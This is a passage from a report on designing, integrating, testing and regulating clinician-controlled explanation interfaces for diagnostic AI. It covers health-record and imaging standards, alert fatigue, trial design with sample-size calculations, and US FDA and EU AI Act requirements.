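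With any of these triggers, clinicians who learn that the software opens extra detail on doubtful films may read a plain screen as reassurance. The four films that both triggers missed would then look safer than the ones they flagged. A line such as "No warnings; this is not a check on the diagnosis" might help a little, but people tend to stop reading lines they see every day.

Adaptation also makes it hard for colleagues to discuss a case. Suppose an emergency doctor phones the radiologist about the 70-year-old with the cough. The doctor's screen shows a list of findings and three similar cases, and the radiologist's shows "pneumonia, 0.82". Unless they know that their screens differ, the doctor may assume that the radiologist has also seen the similar cases. A clinician comparing two of her own patients may also take the longer explanation as a sign of the more serious case, when the software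 had a different reason to show more.

### A level that the clinician can override

These difficulties suggest dividing the choice according to who has the information. The clinician knows her language, preferred format and questions, so she should set those. The software has data on its own confidence, how unusual the film is, and whether her recorded reading differs from its own, so it should use those to propose how much to show. It should not use her seniority, except to set a default vocabulary that she can change.

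On the 70-year-old's film, the radiologist might record "heart failure" before the AI's result appears. The AI's result is pneumonia at 0.82, so the software would open a panel headed "Opened because your reading and the software's differ." The panel would list what favours each diagnosis, such as an enlarged heart for heart failure. She could close it, ask for similar films, or run a what-if query. If she had recorded "pneumonia", she would have seen the label, the score and a button for more.

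The line giving the reason matters because it shows the reader that a rule opened the panel, and which one, so she doesn't mistake a routine prompt for an alarm. She can also judge whether the rule makes sense. If the line reads "Opened because this film is unlike the software's training films", she learns something about the AI that a heatmap would not have shown her.

The clinician should have more freedom to expand an explanation than to hide it. She should always be able to open more detail, and she should be able to close a panel on the film in front of her. If she switches off the prompt for every future film, however, she can't know which of them will need it, so the software could reasonably ask her to renew that choice every few weeks. The emergency doctor and the radiologist should each be able to bring up the other's view while they talk.

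Xu and colleagues' results give some support to parts of this arrangement. Recording a reading first did not clearly harm final accuracy, and less experienced readers followed the AI more. Their experiments do not show that a panel that opens when the clinician and the AI disagree leads to better diagnoses, or that clinicians would read it. A hurried trainee can type the first diagnosis that comes to mind, close whatever opens, and accept the AI's answer. The software would then wrongly record an independent reading, a disagreement and a considered change of mind.

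## How can such an interface fit into clinical software and working time?

A panel that opens when the clinician's assessment differs from the AI's output needs space on a screen that other companies' software usually fills already. Diagnostic AI can appear in the electronic health record, a radiology or pathology viewer, or its own window, and this location largely determines which controls the clinician can have.

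Ward staff read results and write orders in the health record. An outside program can usually add a score, a short message or a link there, but rarely a slider or a graph. Radiologists work in an image viewer connected to the hospital's image archive, a combination they call PACS. The viewer can show or hide the AI's marks on an image, but it usually has no way to query the model. Weasis, for example, displays heatmaps, outlines and measurements from AI programs, but its base version runs no models.

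Pathology viewers have fewer agreed rules. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes detailed instructions for using medical data standards, and its pathology instructions borrowed their rules for transferring images from radiology. *Specialize Radiology Transactions in DPIA to add Options and Display Requirements* (Clunie, 2025) proposed adding display requirements to the pathology instructions only in December 2025.

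A separate window allows every control, including what-if queries, image search and chat. But the clinician may have to log in and find the patient again, and if she picks the wrong name from the list, the answer and its explanation will be about a different patient. Most integration work tries to keep the full range of controls without these problems.

### One request, from the chart and back

The ward doctor's patient has a sepsis risk of 0.34. The standard for the first part of her request is *CDS Hooks*, from HL7, a body that writes standards for exchanging health data. A hook is a moment in the clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order, when the record system calls outside services.

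When a clinician opens a patient's chart, the record system sends the patient's identifier to the sepsis service. It can also include data the service has requested in advance, such as the latest lactate and breathing rate. Sending these together saves time, which matters because HL7 expects a reply in about half a second.

The service replies with a card, whose summary must be shorter than 140 characters. That is enough for an honest short version of the earlier example:

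"Sepsis risk 0.34 (alert at 0.25; base 0.10): lactate +0.09, breathing rate +0.07, age +0.04, all other factors +0.04"

This takes 116 characters, and the figures add up. The card can also hold longer text, but the record system may hide it behind a link unless the card is urgent. The service's developers therefore can't count on anyone seeing a warning there.

The doctor clicks a link on the card to open a fuller view. HL7's *SMART App Launch* covers this step. It is part of SMART on FHIR, a set of rules for running outside apps with a health record (FHIR is HL7's data format). The record system sends the app the IDs of the patient and visit she has open, and the app can start without a second login if the hospital's system supports single sign-on. The card can also pass the app a short piece of text, which developers could use to identify the stored prediction so that the app explains the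 0.34 she saw and not a newer figure. Neither standard fully specifies how this text is passed, so a hospital should test it before relying on it.

In the app, she sets the lactate to normal and gets 0.24. That exchange runs between the app and its maker's server, and neither standard covers it. The app can also receive incomplete data without any visible error, because the record system may grant it fewer permissions than it requested, or leave some results out of a search while still reporting success. If the breathing rate is missing, for example, the model will run on slightly different data from those that produced the original 0.34. The app should therefore re-run the model on the unchanged data first and, if the result is not 0.34, show a warning before it accepts any what-if query.

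The doctor decides to repeat the blood test. If the card included that order as a suggestion, she can accept it and the record system will create the order. If the hospital allows it, the app can instead write to the record directly. The permissions are broad, and HL7 notes that an app with permission to add blood pressure readings can add other observations too. Developers must make sure that the hypothetical normal lactate value she typed never enters the record as a laboratory result.

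Afterwards, the record system can report to the service whether she accepted or dismissed the card, with a reason if she gave one. It sends nothing if she ignored the card, and the feedback message has no field for whether she opened the longer text. A hospital that wants to know how often clinicians read explanations has to count this in its own record system or in the app.

The old card may remain after its contents are out of date. A hook represents a user action, so if the repeat lactate comes back normal an hour later, the new result doesn't necessarily trigger another call, and the card may keep showing 0.34 until her next action replaces it. HL7 describes stale guidance as a critical safety issue and has asked developers how to handle it. Each card should at least show the time of its newest data. A service that must warn staff at night, when nobody has the chart open, needs another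 channel, such as a message to the nurse in charge.

CDS Hooks could partly support opening detail when the clinician and the AI disagree. Some hooks send a service the orders a doctor is drafting, so the service could detect that she is treating heart failure when its own output is pneumonia. It could then return a link marked to open without a click. However, the record system may ignore that mark, and a drafted order is only indirect evidence of her diagnosis.

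### Marks on the film

Image viewers receive AI results through DICOM, the standard for storing and sending medical images. The crudest method is a screenshot of the image with the AI's marks drawn into it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, a 2026 consultation draft, accepts screenshots for now but prefers marks that the reader can switch off, mainly because trainees should form their own interpretation first and cannot "unsee" marks that are part of the image. Radiology Today's *Imaging Informatics* points out that screenshots also add work. If the AI has measured a lung nodule, the radiologist has to dictate the measurement into her report, whereas a structured result can fill it in automatically.

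With structured results, the viewer receives the finding, the measurement, the outline and the heatmap as separate items. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) requires the viewer to let the reader show or hide each item and adjust how strongly a heatmap covers the film. The viewer provides these controls over complexity, so they work the same way for every AI product that follows the rules. However, according to RSNA's *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value*, many products come from companies new to medicine that do not support the established standards.

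The IHE rules also include an optional form of progressive disclosure called a result tree. In the IHE example, two programs examine a chest scan. One finds eight lung nodules and gives a location, size, solidity, margin and risk category for each, plus an overall category. The other finds pneumonia and adds a heatmap. With result trees, the radiologist first sees only two of these 43 items (the overall nodule category and "pneumonia present") and opens the rest as needed.

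A result tree contains only results that existed before the clinician opened it. If she wants to mask the shadow at the base of the lung and see whether the pneumonia score falls, she won't find the result in the archive, because that test wasn't part of the original AI run. IHE's rules don't cover running interactive AI, although a program could store an interactive result in the same format afterwards. For a live query, the viewer has to open an app. The app can use SMART to identify the imaging study on the screen, but HL7 still labels that feature experimental.

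| Route | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot in the archive | A picture with the AI's marks | Any way to remove the marks |
| DICOM structured results | Findings, measurements, outlines, heatmaps and the links between them | New calculations in answer to the reader |
| CDS Hooks | A short message, a suggested order, a link | Any exchange after the reply, except feedback |
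| SMART on FHIR | The user's identity, the open patient, permission to read and write | The what-if query, which the app must handle itself |

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI mark can store a corrected version that refers to the original. IHE has also drafted a profile for recording an assessment of each AI result. Hospitals still have to decide whether a radiologist must approve the results before other clinicians can see them. Without approval, a false nodule in the archive could mislead a referring doctor, who is less able to judge it than a radiologist.

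### Half a second, a minute, seventeen seconds

The reply time that HL7 expects suits a risk score calculated from a few laboratory values, but image analysis takes much longer. AuntMinnie's *Integrated AI-PACS lightens chest imaging load* describes a system that averaged one minute per X-ray and two per CT scan, including delivery to the archive, on 1,000 chest examinations over two months. That delay is acceptable while the film waits in the queue. But if a what-if query on the film has to go through the same process, a radiologist with a long list will probably stop after one question.

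Developers can prepare some answers in advance. For a risk model with 40 inputs, setting each input to normal in turn takes 40 extra runs, which the service can finish before the doctor opens the app. Doing the same for every pair of inputs takes 780 runs. For images, the service could prepare a separate version of the film for each outlined region, with that region masked. These prepared answers cover the most predictable questions, and other questions would still take the slower route.

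The time a clinician spends reading is often the larger burden. Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians, who needed about 17 seconds to read the quickest chart. At that rate, reading an explanation for each of the radiologist's 200 films would take 57 minutes. Reading them only for the 58 films on which the combined triggers in the earlier example opened detail would take 16 minutes. Timings from two people reading charts of blood values are a poor guide to how long a radiologist would take with films, but showing explanations on fewer films clearly saves more time than making each one slightly quicker to read.

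Clicks also take time. A radiologist reads with one hand on the mouse and her eyes on the images, often while dictating. One key should hide and restore the AI's marks, and another should open the next level of detail, so that she never has to look away to find a button. Voice commands would suit her if the software can tell them apart from dictation. Otherwise, a command such as "show similar cases" may end up in the patient's report.

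Placing AI inside clinicians' usual software seems to affect whether it saves time. AuntMinnie (2025) reported that researchers who added AI to knee MRI reporting without building it into the workflow saw a disappointing effect on reporting time. In contrast, *Association of an Electronic Health Record Add-on App for Neonatal Bilirubin Management* (2019) estimated that a SMART app for newborn jaundice saved about a minute per use. The researchers extrapolated this to more than 300,000 hours of clinicians' time a year if every eligible American birth were included, which assumes about five uses for each of 3.4 million births. The app did one narrow job based on a clear guideline, so the saving may not carry over to a tool designed for exploration.

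### An empty screen

A blank space beside a film can mean that the AI found nothing, that it failed, or that nobody ran it. The difference matters because a missing warning can mislead radiologists, as in the mammography study, and a crash would look the same as a negative result.

IHE's rules only partly help with this. They require AI programs to record negative results, so "no pneumonia found" can appear as a finding. But IHE treats a failed run as a matter for workflow software, and a viewer that cannot display a result may warn the user, write to a log or do nothing. CDS Hooks has a similar gap. A service returns an empty list when it has no advice and an error code when it lacks the necessary data, but the doctor cannot tell the two apart if the record system displays nothing in either case.

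*Anna*, a platform that connects prediction models to veterinary records, shows a better approach, but its error codes could be mistaken for predictions. It returns −1 when data are missing and −2 when a model fails, in the field that normally holds the prediction. The record system therefore has to translate the codes into words. A doctor should see "No sepsis score: no lactate in the last 24 hours", so that she also knows what to do about it.

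An AI failure can also delay reading. The Royal College of Radiologists wants the AI to finish before a human starts reading, and a message from the AI to move the examination onto the reading list. If the AI crashes and sends no message, the examination could sit unread. The list therefore needs a time limit, after which the examination goes forward with a visible note that the AI result is missing. If the result arrives later, the draft suggests that the radiologist may look again and amend her report, while guarding against being swayed by the AI result.

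If the clinician opens nothing, the software should still show the label, the score and any warning, and it must leave the patient's record unchanged. CDS Hooks allows a service to propose changes that the record system applies without showing them to anyone, but diagnostic AI should not use that feature for a diagnosis.

### What happens after the launch

Clinicians seem to use decision support in only about a third of the cases where they could. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that put uptake at 34.2 per cent across 60 study arms. The review itself grouped 67 hospital papers by how long the system had been running.

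In the first six months after launch, clinicians complained about limited transparency, poor support and lost time. They rarely doubted the accuracy of the input data until months seven to twelve. Between two and five years, studies often found clinicians combining the advice with their own judgement and rejecting it where it did not fit. Workarounds appeared after five years. This gives some support to the forecast from the Australian intensive-care interviews that explanations matter less as people get used to a tool. It also suggests that what-if queries on a doubtful input may become more useful as clinicians learn which inputs go wrong.

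The evidence for both is indirect. Newton and colleagues compared different systems at different ages, and did not follow the same clinicians over time. Unpopular systems may have been abandoned before they were five years old, and so not studied at that age. Only 13 of the papers concerned AI or machine learning alone, and the three cited as evidence that clinicians reject poor advice tested rule-based tools for insulin, antibiotics and chemotherapy. A doctor can learn where a fixed rule fails, but a neural network's mistakes are less regular and may change with the next update.

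Figures for AI tools in daily use are scarcer. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes AI Consult, a language-model assistant built into the records of Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network. Eight months after its introduction, clinicians had used it in 47 per cent of visits. They could choose between several kinds of prompt but strongly preferred one, which suggests that a good default matters more than many options. Some skipped the tool when they felt confident about the case, although the dermatology experiment showed that physicians' confidence can be a poor guide to whether they are right.

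How often people open the evidence behind a summary seems to depend on the case. *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* reports a study in which physicians used a program to summarise complicated patients' records, with links to the original notes. They opened 252 links across 87 reviews, an average of 2.9 per review. The average was 5.8 for one patient, 2.0 for another and 0.9 for the third, so a developer who tested only the third patient might have underestimated how much physicians would use the links. These were study tasks, and the links led to clinical notes, not to reasons for a diagnosis.

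Training can change such habits. Radiologists at UVA can stay in the image viewer while writing reports with links back to the images. AuntMinnie reports that use of the links rose immediately after brief training and then kept growing.

Clinicians also consult chat and evidence tools that have no connection to the diagnostic AI. In the focus-group study *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, participants used OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from the research literature, much as they would consult an informed colleague. They entered details such as laboratory values and discussed possible diagnoses. They trusted it because it gives citations and because they thought it does not hallucinate. This trust is excessive because a real citation may not support the answer, as the experiment with skin specialists showed.

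Physicians rate these tools highly, but the ratings reveal little about how the tools affect decisions. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, a five-day pilot of another assistant, physicians scored the time it saved at 4.27 out of 5, but the study had no comparator. The same paper cites an evaluation in which physicians gave OpenEvidence 3.60 out of 4 and the tool mostly reinforced plans they already had. Such a tool also cannot explain the 0.34 on the sepsis card, because it has no access to the model that produced the score.

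### Too many alerts

Clinicians who receive frequent, unspecific alerts stop paying attention to them, and an explanation won't help if they dismiss the alert unread. Even a fairly accurate model can cause this problem. Suppose a model screens 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. It catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. That is 98 false alerts against 16 true ones, so only one alert in seven is right. Halving the false-positive rate would raise this to one in four.

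Deciding who should not get an alert is therefore at least as useful as explaining the alert. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* applied explanation methods to a hospital's alert records to find when clinicians were least likely to accept an alert. One rule concerned breast cancer screening reminders for hospice patients, and the remedy was to stop sending them. A low acceptance rate alone doesn't justify removing an alert, because clinicians may also be ignoring correct ones, so someone has to check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

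*Rethinking Guideline Delivery in Nephrology* concludes that digital tools work best when they appear at the moment of decision, give brief advice about the particular patient, and link directly to an order or a form. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, likewise found a clear difference between AI built into hospital workflow and AI that sent passive alerts. In one of its examples, a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38 per cent lower with the AI. But the review compares different products for different diseases, and hospitals that integrate AI better may also have more training, more staff and keener managers.

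This suggests that the sepsis service should show a silent score in the patient list for most patients and an interrupting card for a few. The card should include a button for ordering a repeat lactate, since the doctor is likely to want one next. She should be able to dismiss the card without giving a reason. A short optional list of reasons, such as "sample delayed" or "already treating", would let the developers distinguish wrong alerts from late ones.

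## How should such an interface be specified, tested and approved?

A hospital that buys the sepsis service needs evidence that the software meets its stated requirements and that it serves its purpose of helping doctors. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, call the first check verification and the second validation. A what-if panel could pass verification by computing every answer correctly and still fail validation because the doctors who used it caught no more false alarms than before.

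### Six requirements and their tests

| Requirement | Test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The default view shows the result, the score, the time of the newest data and any warning | Clinicians look for five seconds, then state the result and the warning | Mostly judgement |
| Short and long versions agree | A program compares them for several thousand patients | Logic |
| What-if answers match the model | A separate copy of the model recomputes each answer | Arithmetic |
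| Clinicians understand the uncertainty display | Developers compare probabilities with outcomes, and clinicians answer questions about the display | Experiments |
| The clinician can override any automatic setting | Testers reverse each one in a single action | Judgement and law |
| A log records what the software showed and what the clinician opened | Testers rebuild the screen from the log for 100 random cases | Judgement and law |

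There is little experimental evidence for a short default view. Clinicians asked for one in interviews, and the ultrasound experiment found no benefit from fuller explanations, but that result is uncertain because the experiment used a fixed order. The case for putting warnings on the first screen is stronger, because they must also reach clinicians who open nothing else. The test should include failed runs as well as results. If 59 clinicians are tested and all of them read the screens correctly, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of similar clinicians would.

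Software can run the comparison between levels described earlier without clinicians, and can check that the visible factors and the "all other factors" line add up to the displayed risk. If it finds none in 3,000 random patients, contradictions could still occur in about one patient in 1,000. Random sampling can also miss cases where a rule and its wording differ, as they did in the program that predicted heart attacks. Developers should therefore add invented patients with values just above and below every threshold.

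To test the what-if panel, testers change each of the 40 inputs in turn for 1,000 patients, which gives 40,000 answers to check. The answers near the alert level matter most. The testers should also enter impossible values and confirm that the software rejects them. Typed questions need a separate test, in which clinicians write several hundred questions and check how the software interpreted each one. These tests show only that the panel reports the model's output correctly, and nobody has yet shown that correct what-if answers improve diagnoses.

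A display of uncertainty can fail because the numbers are wrong or because people misread them. If the numbers are right, about 80 per cent of the films that the software scores at about 0.80 should show pneumonia. Developers need roughly 250 such films to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Some nurses and ward managers misread a shaded band, taking its highest point for the most uncertain day. Tests should therefore ask clinicians a question with a right answer, such as which of two results is less certain. Asking whether they find the display clear would not reveal such a mistake.

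The override needs a complete list of the software's automatic actions, from opening a panel to choosing a vocabulary. A tester reverses each one, confirms that the change lasts as long as it should, and checks that the score and the patient's record are unchanged.

### What the log should record

For each case, the log should hold the software version, the inputs, everything shown on the screen, and the rule that triggered any panel that opened automatically. It should also record which panels the clinician opened or closed, each what-if query with its answer, and the clinician's decision. If a doctor misses a case of sepsis, an investigator can see whether the warning "no lactate in the last 24 hours" was on the screen. Developers can learn which panels nobody opens, and whether an update changed how often clinicians accept the AI's answer.

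A log showing that a doctor opened an explanation panel doesn't prove that the doctor read it. The log can also do harm if managers use it to rank staff or if lawyers cite an unopened panel against a doctor. Doctors who expect this will open every panel, and the log will no longer show when they wanted help. Hospitals could reduce the problem by restricting access to named records and giving developers only totals.

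### A trial that isolates control

To find out whether control helps, researchers need a trial in which the AI and the cases stay the same and only the explanation differs. They would randomly assign each clinician to one of four arms:

- **Prediction only.** The clinician sees the label, the probability and any warning.
- **Full static explanation.** She also sees every level of the explanation, already open.
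- **Clinician-controlled explanation.** The same material starts closed, and she can open parts of it and run what-if queries.
- **Copied explanation.** She sees exactly what a clinician in the controlled arm opened for the same case, in the same order, but cannot change it.

Psychologists call the last arm a yoked control. Suppose a radiologist in the controlled arm masks the shadow on a film, sees the pneumonia score fall, and then opens two similar cases. Her partner in the copied arm sees the same masked film, new score and two cases. If both do equally well and both beat the full static explanation, the benefit came from the material, and software that selected it well might achieve the same. If the radiologist does better than her partner, choosing the material helped, perhaps because it answered her own doubt. Without this arm, a what-if panel could outperform the static screen only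 because it gave information the screen lacked. None of the experiments described earlier included a yoked control.

Each clinician would read 20 cases in random order and record her own reading of each before seeing the AI's result. The AI should be wrong on perhaps six of the 20, because a detector that errs on 5 per cent of films would otherwise give each reader only about one chance to catch a mistake. The errors should include both false alarms and missed disease. The researchers would measure accuracy separately on the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong, along with time per case and cognitive load. They should compare the arms using everyone assigned to them, including clinicians who never used the controls.

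Accuracy should be reported separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because the extra errors included in a trial distort the average. For example, if the controls raise accuracy by eight points when the AI is wrong and lower it by two points when it is right, they raise overall accuracy by one point in a trial where the AI errs on 30 per cent of cases, but lower it by one point in a clinic where it errs on 10 per cent. Seeing the AI fail so often may also make clinicians warier in the trial than they would be at work.

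### How many readers?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent, with 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists). The number of readings per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to the statistical power. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance.

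This formula treats every reading as independent, but 20 readings by one clinician tend to resemble each other because some clinicians are better than others. If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between two readings by the same person, the number of readings must be multiplied by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs about 2,430 readings, or 122 readers, for a total of 488 readers across all four arms. With a correlation of 0.10, each arm needs about 181 readers.

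Giving each reader more cases reduces the number of readers needed, but not below about 62 per arm. An arm needs about 92 readers if each reads 40 cases, and about 74 if each reads 100. Testing the controlled arm against each of the other three, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the three comparisons, would raise the original 122 readers per arm to about 163.

Testing whether the interface helps readers when the AI is wrong, which is the most important question, takes even more readers. If each of an arm's 122 readers sees six cases the AI got wrong, the arm has 732 readings of such cases. If unaided accuracy on those cases is 30 per cent, the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about eight percentage points. Detecting a rise of five points would take nearly 290 readers per arm.

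| Experiment | Readers | Readings per display |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Kayser and colleagues) | 85, each using every display | 1,700 |
| Radiology cases (Spitzer and colleagues) | 101, in four groups | about 505 |
| Skin disease, physicians only (Xu and colleagues) | 153, in four groups | about 460 |
| Breast ultrasound (Rezaeian and colleagues) | 28, each using every display | 280 |
| Example X-rays (Solomon and colleagues) | 69, each using every display | 207 |
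| AICare, accuracy only | 8, each using both displays | 40 |

When every reader uses every display, differences between readers largely cancel out. On the same assumptions, such an experiment needs about 1,190 readings per display, and only Kayser and colleagues' experiment had that many. Spitzer and colleagues had about 25 radiologists per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points if accuracy starts at 70 per cent. So "no significant difference" in most of these experiments does not rule out an effect that would matter to patients.

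Having every reader use every display would suit a small budget, but clinicians who have explored the AI in one condition carry what they learned into the next. Assigning a separate group of readers to each display avoids this but requires more people.

The calculation also leaves out variation between cases. Suppose the controls help on some films and hinder on others, so that their effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across films. If everyone reads the same 20 films, the choice of films alone gives the average effect a standard error of about 3.4 points, and adding readers will not reduce it. With 200 films it falls to about 1.1 points. The researchers should therefore draw each reader's 20 cases from a large pool and use a statistical model that allows for differences among readers and among cases. The copied arm fits this scheme because each of its readers has the same 20 cases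 as her partner.

### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and included 82 studies in which people judged explanations from a real AI model. From the 274 papers on healthcare applications that remained late in the screening, they excluded 84 that had no evaluation with users, another 39 that did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 that relied on participants without the relevant knowledge, such as lay people judging breast cancer predictions.

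Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report that most evaluations of AI explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. They found no consensus on how to define or measure the qualities of a good explanation, and little advice in earlier frameworks on which qualities to measure in which setting. They propose a shared set of narrowly defined properties, with guidelines for choosing among them according to the system and its users. This would make studies easier to compare. Studies would still need to include cases where the AI is wrong, because an explanation can score well on understanding and trust even among readers it misleads.

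They also excluded studies in which a person simulated the AI, reasoning that real models and explanation methods have limits that a design must take into account. By that rule, the chat experiment in which a human expert answered questions about heatmaps would not count as evidence for a conversational interface.

Regulators have begun to look at explanations directly. The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, brought together healthcare professionals, regulators and data scientists for four workshops. The task, described by Alattal and colleagues, was to classify people as at high or low risk of a heart attack, using data on 10,000 synthetic patients with 22 variables, modelled on anonymised British general-practice records. The group compared a simple logistic regression, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network, which they treated as a black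 box. After a short tutorial, they saw global explanations, local ones made with LIME, and counterfactual cases.

In these data the black-box neural network was unnecessary, because it did no better than logistic regression on any of the four measures reported. Its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it) was 0.80, against 0.90 for logistic regression. The random forest had the highest AUC, at 0.96. Alattal and colleagues say that developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well as a black box. For risk scores based on a few dozen measurements, a specification should start by comparing the two, before anyone designs a panel to explain a neural network.

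The group also considered a pilot study in which clinicians made diagnoses with explanations. Local explanations increased trust and accuracy overall, but overreliance raised concerns about safety and legal responsibility. The group also saw value in global and counterfactual explanations, and called for training. Alattal and colleagues go further, writing that counterfactuals can help clinicians and patients see how to change risk factors and so reverse a bad prediction. A model trained on associations cannot support that use, for the same reasons it cannot answer what-if questions about treatment.

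### American rules

Under American law, some decision-support software is not a medical device at all. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and software must meet them all:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
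- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

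The pneumonia detector fails the first condition because it analyses images. The sepsis service probably fails the fourth. FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions allows independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for it. In the agency's examples, software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker can escape enforcement if it meets the other conditions, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A what-if panel doesn't help a sepsis service to qualify, because the doctor would still lack time.

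Software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values has a better chance of avoiding FDA's device rules. It may suggest several diagnoses. If it suggests only one because the alternatives are highly improbable, FDA does not intend to enforce those rules. The professional must still review and finalise the result.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how the developers built and validated the algorithm, and its known limits. It also recommends that the output show what is unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values. FDA wants a presentation that "avoids information overload", puts the most relevant information first and makes further detail available. This is close to progressive disclosure, but FDA does not require that approach.

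FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which includes following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared. But the condition concerns what the software is intended to enable. FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet it, but does not ask for evidence that clinicians catch errors. The skin specialists who read every cited passage and still accepted wrong answers had the basis for the advice in front of them.

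### European rules

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. Most diagnostic AI falls into this group, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Industry associations wanted only the medical device rules to apply, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. Legislators rejected it, so manufacturers must meet both the AI Act and the device rules.

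Developers have more time to comply than the original EU AI Act gave them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, start on 2 December 2027. A model already on the market before its date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Frequent retraining may therefore end a model's exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

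These duties may be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product rules already provide equivalent protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

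Three sets of legal duties currently affect an explanation interface, the first of which concerns information. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where applicable, the system's technical ability to explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system that does not explain individual results.

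Human oversight is the second. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. An interface that lets a radiologist close a panel and record a different diagnosis would meet part of this. The Act doesn't require that she control the length of the explanation or the questions she can ask, so clinician control is one way to comply and a static screen may be another. Awareness of automation bias is hard to inspect. A manufacturer could point to a sentence in the manual, but the trial described above, with its separate score for cases the AI got wrong, would be much better evidence.

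According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. Manufacturers are not required to record which explanation the clinician saw or opened, so the log in the specification goes further than the law. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A missed cancer may come to light years later, so it would be better for the hospital to keep the logs for as long as the patient's record. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and could tell staff then what the log contains.

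Patients have only a limited legal right to an explanation. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, writes that the EU AI Act gives them legal grounds to seek one. But Article 86 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*) covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III. It doesn't cover a pneumonia detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. European data protection law offers safeguards against decisions based solely on automated processing. Because a clinician usually makes the final decision, Ankolekar points out, the human oversight meant to protect patients may also weaken their right to an explanation.
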